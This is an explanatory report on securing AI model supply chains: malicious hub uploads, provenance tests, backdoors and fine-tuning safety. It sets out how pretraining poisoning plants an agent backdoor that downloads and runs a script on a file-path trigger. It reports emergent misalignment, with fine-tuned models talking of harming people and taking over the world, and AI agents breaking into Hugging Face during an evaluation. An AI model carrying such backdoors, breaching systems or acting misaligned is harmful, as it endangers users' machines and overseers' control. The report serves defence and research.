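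If B had checked only the templates on November 25, it would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's models. B should record the exact version it scanned and refuse later changes until it has scanned them too. It can also replace the supplied template with one that its own engineers have read.

These attacks are rare. On November 26 malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000. Together they had 2,428 downloads. All five contained GGUF files, which most repositories don't. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000.

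Both rates come from a single day and leave out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, including those JFrog had reported two days earlier. The number of repositories is also a poor indicator of how many people are at risk. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described one repository that impersonated an OpenAI model and showed over 200,000 downloads before its removal, about 80 times as many as malspark's five repositories combined.

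### Why a hub is the right place to scan files

Buyers can share the result of a malware scan, because a program that steals passwords is dangerous in any product. The hub also has the file before any buyer opens it and can remove it for all of them at once.

False alarms are also easier to handle centrally. If a scanner wrongly flagged one clean repository in 10,000, it would raise about 327 false alarms across the site while looking for malspark's five. A hub can pay people to examine 327 repositories, but a small developer may ignore a warning about a model it needs.

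The hub can also favor formats that allow fewer attacks. The safetensors format stores only weights and their descriptions, and its loader rejects any file with extra bytes at the end, which rules out Mir2k's hiding place. But the templates that accompany safetensors models can carry hidden instructions.

Hugging Face already runs scanners from several companies, and their record is mixed. Two of them missed Pluto's impostors because they looked for known malware and dangerous file types, while the impostors did their harm through otherwise ordinary Python code. A fake Qwen2 model in March was just a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) found that after three days and 108 downloads, every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet finished. A hub could at least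 hold back new uploads until the scans finish.

Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five of malspark's repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another model hub, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its hash, without downloading it. Hubs could catch such copies automatically if they shared the hashes of files they remove.

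Model hubs can also be attacked. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to the company's later account, as relayed by the security firm Elastic, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to security challenges in five datasets.

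### Testing whether one model descends from another

A file can be free of malware and still contain the wrong model. If the supplier publishes a signed hash, the buyer can check in seconds whether the file is an exact copy. Quantized and fine-tuned versions have new hashes, so this check can't show which model they came from, and some suppliers don't say. The buyer has good reason to find out, because the original model's license may forbid the buyer's use, the new version may have inherited a backdoor, and synthetic data from a related model can pass on hidden traits.

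One kind of ancestry test, described in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), compares models' outputs. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, and records the word each model predicts next. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent much more often than with the unrelated models, it probably descends from that parent.

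With invented numbers, suppose the suspect agrees with the closest unrelated model on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with A's model on 55%. If the true rate of agreement were 40%, the result would typically vary by about

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance. It could still have another cause, such as two unrelated models learning from much of the same text. The choice of unrelated models for comparison therefore matters a great deal.

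Across collections totaling more than 600 models, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. B should trust a positive result less when a smaller share of the models it tests are real descendants. For example, suppose a test finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If 100 of 1,000 tested models are descendants, about 90% of the positive results will be correct, but if only ten are, fewer than half will be.

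When B has the weights of both models, it can use a more sensitive test. Each layer of a neural network contains many units, and their order is arbitrary because training starts from random numbers. If two models were trained separately, unit 17 of one should resemble unit 17 of the other no more than it resembles the other's unit 402. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in the same order.

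The tester therefore measures how well the units of the two models line up, shuffles the units of one model at random, and measures again. After *T* shuffles, the probability of so good a match by chance is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*)

where *k* is the number of shuffles that matched at least as well as the original order. If none of 999 shuffles does, *p* is 0.001. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, applied tests of this type to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units before publishing it, which would not change its answers, so the researchers also designed a version that first works out which units correspond. That version gives no exact probability.

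A positive result shows where a model came from, but not what has happened to it since. A copy of Llama with a backdoor would pass any of these tests because it is still descended from Llama.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Ancestry tests have caused a public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, an open model from the Chinese company Huawei. The group compared how much the weights varied from layer to layer in Pangu and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. It concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by altering Qwen instead of training it from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licenses for the open-source code it used.

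A correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how high unrelated models of similar design score on the same measure. Such models may develop similar patterns from layer to layer just because their layers do similar jobs. This objection applies less to a test based on the order of the units, because similar design gives no reason for two models' units to be in the same order. Huawei could have offered stronger evidence than either side's statistics, since only the maker has the training logs and intermediate weights.

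### A backdoor planted before the model became an agent

Even an authentic model from an honest supplier may have learned something harmful from its training data. Developers used to have some reason to hope that later training would remove it. A base model first goes through pretraining, a long stage in which it learns from web text, and then through several shorter stages that teach it to follow instructions. Developers control the data in those later stages much more closely.

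Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in October in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They assumed an attacker who can put documents on the web but knows nothing about how the developer will train the model.

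The attacker wanted the agent to download a script from a particular web address and run it. Since the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one planted behavior would give lasting control over the victim's machine. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on computers at Anthropic, where several of the researchers work.

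They also tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. The factual documents worked far better. With the file-path trigger, they led the largest agent to issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than a learned belief.

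The next table shows how effective the backdoor from the factual documents was at each stage. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After training on preferred answers | After practice on command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
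| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare marks, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor became much more visible after the first clean training stage, probably because the freshly pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. A supplier that tested only that model could easily have missed the backdoor. The later stages barely weakened it.

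Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents never issued the command on 300 normal requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the attack prompts without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After the final stage, the poisoned agents chose the right opening word for a command slightly more often than the clean agent did (67.2% against 64.6%).

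### How far to trust the result

The averages combine runs with very different results. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, the final figure ranged from 24% to 84%. Counting 32 attempts also makes the attack look more reliable than it is, though the largest agent issued the command in 51% of single attempts, which is enough to do damage.

The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data, whereas 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues' simpler backdoor. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-marks trigger, the agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate of 0.8%. Nobody has shown that a few thousand documents would plant a dependable backdoor of this kind.

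The clean training was also much shorter than what large developers do, with about 150,000 example answers and 200 practice tasks, and it left out the middle stage of high-quality text that many of them add. However, the backdoor grew stronger with every increase in model size, and commercial models are far larger than 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check.

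The planted behavior was a single fixed command. It is still unknown whether web documents could as easily teach a coding agent to add subtle security holes suited to each program, or teach B's app to leave out allergies for one clinic's patients.

### Why a buyer's own tests can miss the trigger

If B knew the trigger, it could expose the largest agent's backdoor in one or two attempts, but the trigger is hard to guess. Suppose it appears by chance in one request in 10,000 and works half the time. B would have about a 5% chance of seeing the malicious command in 1,000 ordinary test requests and would need about 60,000 requests for a 95% chance. At that rate, a product that handles 100,000 requests a day would issue the command about five times a day.

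An attacker can make a backdoor much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs of American software and the name of a particular company. If each trigger appears independently in one request in 10,000, both appear together in one in 100 million, and no realistic amount of random testing will find the combination.

For agents, a final check just before each action is more promising. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command to do harm, so Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do, screening its commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A medical scribe doesn't issue commands, but B can apply the same idea by using separate software to compare the allergies in each transcript with those in the finished note.

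### Scanners for backdoored weights

Researchers have also tried to find backdoors without guessing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the strongest published scanners, developed at Microsoft. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples that gave them a backdoor.

The scanner first prompts the model with the markers that normally open a conversation, which often makes the model repeat pieces of its training data. It then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's internal attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answers unusually uniform. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and reports the most likely triggers.

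The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) trained to produce one fixed response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner requires the weights, so B couldn't use it on a model that runs only on A's computers. It also works best when the trigger is fixed text and the response varies little. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor is a harder case. Its trigger is a family of paths, and the model learned it from hundreds of thousands of differently worded documents, so there may be no single memorized example to extract.

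Another approach is to detect a backdoor when its trigger appears in real use. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that they had given backdoors. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They used the difference between the two recordings as a direction and measured how far the model's activity on later prompts pointed that way. A prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time.

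This is impressive for such a simple method, especially one that needs no examples of the trigger. But the researchers warned that the way they inserted the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect. A backdoor that arises from web text may be harder to detect, and an attacker who knows about the probe may be able to train a model to avoid it. Banerjee and Aarne consider the field of model auditing significantly underdeveloped.

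### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious supplier can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans.

The firm first trains an honest model, *f*. It then creates a private key and a public key for digital signatures, and adds a step that treats the least important digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest. Writing *x* for the application, *m* for its main part and *s* for those last digits, the new model is:

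- *g*(*x*) = approve, if *s* is a valid signature on *m*
- *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise

Anyone with the private key can get a loan by adjusting a few digits, such as the cents in a bank balance. However many tests the bank runs, it would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which *g* and *f* differ. Seeing some of the fraudulent applications doesn't help it find others, because a signature on one application is not valid for another.

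This proof applies to any kind of model, provided that secure digital signatures exist and that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. If the bank had the weights, it might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

The paper's second result applies to buyers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple training methods. In one of them, random Fourier features, the developer generates a large set of random numbers, uses them to transform the data, and trains only the final layer. A malicious developer can choose numbers that contain a backdoor but still look random. Telling them apart from numbers without a backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

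No such proof covers large language models, which learn all their layers in a different way. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They hid a backdoor behind cryptographic checks in the type of network that language models use, so that even someone with the weights could not work out an input that triggers it. An investigator might still notice that the network contained something unusual.

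Both constructions assume a skilled and dishonest supplier who controls the weights directly. The proofs therefore show that B can't rely on inspection alone if it has reason to distrust A itself. In that case, B needs evidence about how A made the model, or a different supplier. The proofs don't show that scanners will fail against poisoned data, because a stranger who posts documents on the web doesn't control the weights directly.

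### Checks that only the maker can make

The base-model supplier can do several things that no buyer can. It can save copies of the weights throughout training and use them to find when a strange behavior first appeared. It can search its training data for a suspicious phrase. It can also let an outside auditor choose the random numbers for a training run, which would block the random-features attack because that attack depends on the supplier choosing them.

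The training data might also let A detect the poison in the agent study, although Hu and colleagues expect it to be hard to filter because the factual documents read like ordinary technical writing. The attack needs the same web address in every document. If an obscure address turned up in thousands of documents about unrelated subjects, next to commands that download and run a script, A would have good reason to investigate. B couldn't run this search because it receives only the weights.

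A can also decide what its model never learns. This matters most for open weights, because anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a more durable protection in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text that could help someone make biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

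The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Teaching a model a subject is much harder than getting it to stop refusing to discuss one it already knows.

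The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could still read and use it. A user with the right documents, or a product with a web search tool, can therefore get around the filter without retraining the model. Filtering helps most against people who don't already have the information and can't easily find it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to the model's other abilities. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest filtered model was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

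Their choice of subject shows why A can't make this decision equally well for every customer. A model that knows no medicine would be safer in some products but useless as the base for B's notes app. Even a narrower filter, aimed at dangerous viruses, might remove facts that an infectious-disease clinic needs. B therefore has to ask A what it filtered and test the model on the clinical vocabulary B's app uses. If B connects the app to a medical database, it must also check what the database contains, because A's filter doesn't affect text in the prompt.

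## Checks on fine-tuning and fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning is the hardest entry point to check because it changes the weights that A tested. B fine-tunes A's base model after A has finished testing it, but still upstream of the clinic that buys the app, and B may repeat the process every few months with new notes.

If A runs the job as a service, it needs to check whether B's data will remove the base model's safeguards, by accident or on purpose. B needs to check whether A trained the right model on the right notes and delivered the result.

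### How harmless data weakens safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that received a 5, the worst grade. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

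No honest customer would do that, but the researchers also tried popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct also includes pictures.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
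| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a serious loss in one category may not show in an average score.

Both models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models after ordinary fine-tuning on school math problems. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the loss can reach its full extent after as few as 100 harmless examples.

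Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Some blame a few unusual training examples, and others blame settings that change the weights too aggressively. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The cause matters to a fine-tuning service because removing unusual examples won't help much if any new training can overwrite the old.

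### Mixed results for medical models

The evidence closest to B's app comes from models already adapted to medicine. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous questions on subjects such as overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while three medical versions of Llama 3.1 8B did so for 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%.

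UltraMedical was the worst of the three. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models as controllers for care robots, it was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical model families became less safe. So a model can look better or worse after medical training depending on the test.

These studies compared finished models from different developers, who may have changed several things at once. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test with multi-turn conversations, made a cleaner comparison by matching two medical models with the exact models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.

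A newer base model doesn't guarantee a safer starting point either. In the test by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the questions, more than the much smaller Llama model did.

B also has to decide what counts as safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models for compliance with risky requests and for harmful answers. Compliance was generally more common than harmful answers, because models often gave a safe answer without refusing. A test that counts only refusals as safe would mark those answers as failures. Refusing can also be a failure for a medical scribe, since a doctor who treats an overdose needs a note about it.

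### Emergent misalignment

Besides removing a model's refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make the model behave badly without such a request. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and talked of harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

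The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can do some damage. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, three showed it in one of two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both. These two are very large, with more than 200 billion weights each.

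This is reassuring for developers who use small models, though insecure code may be a mild test. An earlier study cited in the same paper found that training Qwen3-32B on insecure code had no effect, but training it on bad medical advice made about 42% of its answers misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on bad financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty reduced the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

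### Screening the data before a job

A fine-tuning service can check a customer's data file before training begins, as Microsoft does automatically. If the file contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories, such as self-harm or violence.

Older screening tools were weak even against openly harmful text. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful requests and the matching answers through three of them:

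| Tool | Requests flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst grade, so a capable model can flag harmful examples well. But Alpaca and Dolly contained nothing harmful to flag. Data can also teach harmful behavior even when each item looks harmless.

Hospital notes present the opposite problem because they routinely describe self-harm and assault, so a strict screen could reject B's file even though it contains accurate medical records. The service also has to read the notes to screen them, which patients may not have agreed to. B should resolve both issues before it uploads anything.

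### Limiting what a job can change

The service controls the training, so it can restrict how far the model moves. One method adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

*L* = *L*_task + λ · *D*

The goal of training is to make *L* as small as possible. *L*_task measures the errors on the customer's examples, and *D* measures how much the new model's predictions differ from the original's on the same text. A larger λ keeps the model closer to the original but can stop it from learning the task.

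*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared this penalty with four other defenses. The penalty prevented most emergent misalignment, but the model did poorly on an invented kind of arithmetic that required it to depart from its earlier behavior. Two other methods deliberately push the model toward bad behavior during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. These methods worked well in ordinary fine-tuning, but they could stop a model from learning at all when it was trained by trial and error.

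Mixing general examples of good behavior into the customer's data did not hold back learning. With randomly chosen examples, however, it gave only moderate protection and made some answers incoherent. The researchers got better results by choosing the examples with a score:

*s* = (*L*_mis − *L*_good) / *L*_good

*L*_good is a well-behaved model's error in predicting an example's answer, and *L*_mis is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) If the errors are 1.0 and 1.5, the score is 0.5. The misaligned models predict high-scoring examples much less accurately than the well-behaved model does, so training on these examples should counteract misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, which led to incoherent answers on other prompts, so the researchers removed them. This version gave the best overall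 results, though Kaczér and colleagues consider no method perfect.

Mixing safety examples into the training data has worked less well against the loss of refusals that ordinary fine-tuning causes. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate was still 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

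A service can also stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping before it appeared would keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of it by step 8 of 40 and was not yet misaligned.

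This method requires testing the saved copies. OpenAI's service saves one copy per pass through the data, and each run in the experiment was a single pass, so each run produced only one copy, which is too few. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

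### Testing the result

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests the new model after a fine-tuning job in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. Microsoft also tests each model before the customer can deploy it, but keeps only the result of whether the model is deployable.

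Neither company's check would detect a scribe that omits allergies. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well. A model could also get worse in all 13 categories and still pass a fixed threshold in each. To detect such a decline, the service should give the same prompts to the original model and compare the results.

That comparison needs enough prompts to distinguish a real change from chance. If unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 4.8%, as with the mildest of the medical Llama models, a test of 1,100 questions would show an increase from about 18 unsafe answers to 53, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A test of 100 questions would show an increase from about two to five, which could easily be due to chance.

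A service's safety test can change between runs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that a model fine-tuned on a dataset for planning data analysis passed, but a later model trained on the same data with the same settings failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Customers can't tell from such results whether the old pass or the new failure was the mistake, so services should number each version of their test and record that number with the result.

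If a model fails, the service may be able to repair it without another training run. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the part of the original model's internal activity associated with refusals and copying it into the fine-tuned model's weights. B would then have to repeat its accuracy tests because the repair changes the weights again.

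### An AI auditor for fine-tuning jobs

A stronger check combines evidence from before and after a fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read examples, question both models and design its own tests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

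The researchers tried it on eight malicious jobs that had passed the usual screening and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs that it flagged when they set the score threshold to allow false alarms in at most 1% of audits of harmless jobs.

| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
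| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All the tools, including tests based on the data | 56.2% |

The combination does so much better because the agent can use the data to decide what to test. This is a good argument for having the service do the check, because a clinic that receives the finished app can query the models but can't inspect the data.

The false-alarm rate is quite uncertain because each setup had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% is a single false alarm. When the researchers raised the threshold to eliminate that false alarm, detection with all the tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. When another agent instead reviewed ten separate audits, detection was 49.4%, with no false alarms.

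Even at a true false-alarm rate of 1%, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs and ten are malicious. The agent would flag about six of those and 100 harmless ones. People could review those 106 jobs instead of all 10,000, but the service shouldn't block customers automatically. It also has to limit repeat attempts. If each attempt has a 56% chance of detection, independent of the others, an attacker who can try three times has an 82% chance of getting at least one job through.

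Some false alarms had a real basis. One job that taught a model Kashmiri, for example, also left it slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted the alert as a false alarm because nobody intended harm, but B would want to know about the change. A service could send B a warning and reserve suspension for cases with evidence of harmful intent.

### What the customer can check

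B can't inspect A's training run, but it can test the tuned model. Before uploading the notes, B should hold some back and use them to compare the tuned model with the original. If the tuned model is no better at B's abbreviations, something has gone wrong.

B can also run a trial job with an invented abbreviation in the notes. If the model later expands the abbreviation correctly, A must have used at least some of the data. The trial doesn't show that A used all the data, or that A added nothing else. After release, B can run a fixed set of transcripts through the model every week and investigate any sudden change in the notes, since a change may mean that A has replaced the model.

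None of this shows whether A copied the patient records or deleted them afterward, so B has to rely on a contract and an audit of A.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

B could know much more about the run if A supplied a cryptographic proof of it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. The clinic could therefore check how A made the model without seeing any patient's notes.

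Before training, A publishes three short values, ideally in an independent registry so that it can't change them later:

- the hash of the starting weights
- the root of a Merkle tree that covers every note, with its source, license and processing
- the hash of a manifest that fixes the training settings, the rules for choosing notes and any limits on each type of data

Each training step uses a small batch of notes to adjust the weights. For every step, A's software proves that the batch came from the published tree, that the adjustment follows from the batch under the published settings, and that the step began with the weights left by the previous one. It then combines these proofs into one. If A used a note from outside the tree, skipped a step or changed the learning rate, the proof would fail. The researchers tested this by changing the learning rate, and the proof failed.

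The calculation is slightly approximate, because proof systems work with whole numbers and need simpler versions of some functions. The resulting models were 2% to 3% worse at predicting text. The system is also practical only for training adapters, not all of a model's weights.

On a server with several large GPUs, proving one training step took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under 200 milliseconds. If B makes one pass over its 100,000 notes in batches of 64, it will run about 1,560 steps, which would take 7 to 14 hours to prove. This would be acceptable for a model that B updates every few months. However, the paper doesn't give the model's name or size, so the proving time for B's app could be quite different.

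### Why a valid proof can cover bad data

The proof shows that A trained on the notes in the tree, but not that the notes were any good. Poisoned notes, hospital C's missing "null" and a false license entry would all pass, as they would with a signed provenance record. A backdoor in the starting weights would also pass, because the proof takes those weights as given.

The proof ends with the hash of the finished weights. If B receives the adapter file, it can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the proof. If A keeps the file, B still doesn't know that the model it logs in to use is the one in the proof. A would need to add evidence from attested hardware about what its servers are running.

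### When an upstream result expires

A model's test result usually expires with a specific change rather than with age. The change might be fine-tuning, quantization or new instructions sent with every request. Whoever tests a model should therefore state, with each result, the exact version tested and the changes that would invalidate the result.

For B's notes app, the facts about the past mostly survive a fine-tune and the results about behavior don't:

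| Earlier result | After B's fine-tune |
|---|---|
| The base file matches A's signed hash | Still true of the base file, but the new weights or adapter need their own hash |
| A's license allows medical use | Still applies, along with C's and D's agreements |
| The sources of A's training data | Still true, but B must add the hospitals' notes |
| C's patients agreed to share their records | Still true, unless somebody withdraws |
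| A's files contain no malicious code | True of those files only, so B must scan the new ones |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Expired |
| The model records doses and allergies accurately | Expired |
| The model works equally well for different groups of patients | Expired |
| Testers found no backdoor | Expired |

The last entry is strict because further training can bring out a backdoor that was already in the model, as clean training did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, even though B's notes are unlikely to add a new one.

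An adapter has the same problem. It leaves A's file unchanged, so the hash still matches, but the clinic uses the base model and adapter together, and A never tested that combination.

Expiry also changes the earlier model of residual risk, which assumed that a fault stays fixed once A has fixed it. Suppose fine-tuning brings back a share *r* of the faults that A caught. With the upstream check alone, the risk becomes:

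*p*(1 − *u*) + *rpu* + *q*

With the invented numbers from the top row of that table (*p* = 0.02, *u* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.01), the upstream check left a risk of 0.018 and the final check 0.021. If *r* is more than 0.25, the upstream check would leave more risk than the final check. Judging by the medical Llama models, *r* can be high for refusals, but it is zero for unlawful records that A removed from its training data, unless B puts them back.

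B's own test results also expire, sometimes because of a decision by A. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and suggests GPT-5.4 nano as a new base. Customers who follow this advice have to repeat all their behavioral tests, because none of their findings about the old model are certain to hold for the new one.

### Services that keep the weights and weights that anyone can change

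A service that keeps the weights can enforce its checks by refusing a file, limiting the changes, testing the result and withdrawing a model later found to be dangerous. If A publishes the weights instead, anybody can fine-tune them on a private computer, and no one else will screen the data or test the result. A can make some protections more durable, for instance by filtering dangerous subjects out of the original training data, but it can't require anybody to test the new version.

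Open weights give an honest customer more control. B can hash the files, save copies during training, examine the model's internal activity and keep using one version for as long as it likes. The hospitals' notes can also stay on B's computers. But B has to do all the safety testing that a service might have done.

This choice is becoming more urgent for OpenAI's customers. The company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Their models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. Some of these customers may move to open-weight models, and those that relied on OpenAI's 13-category test will need to replace it.

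## Who must check, who pays and who audits

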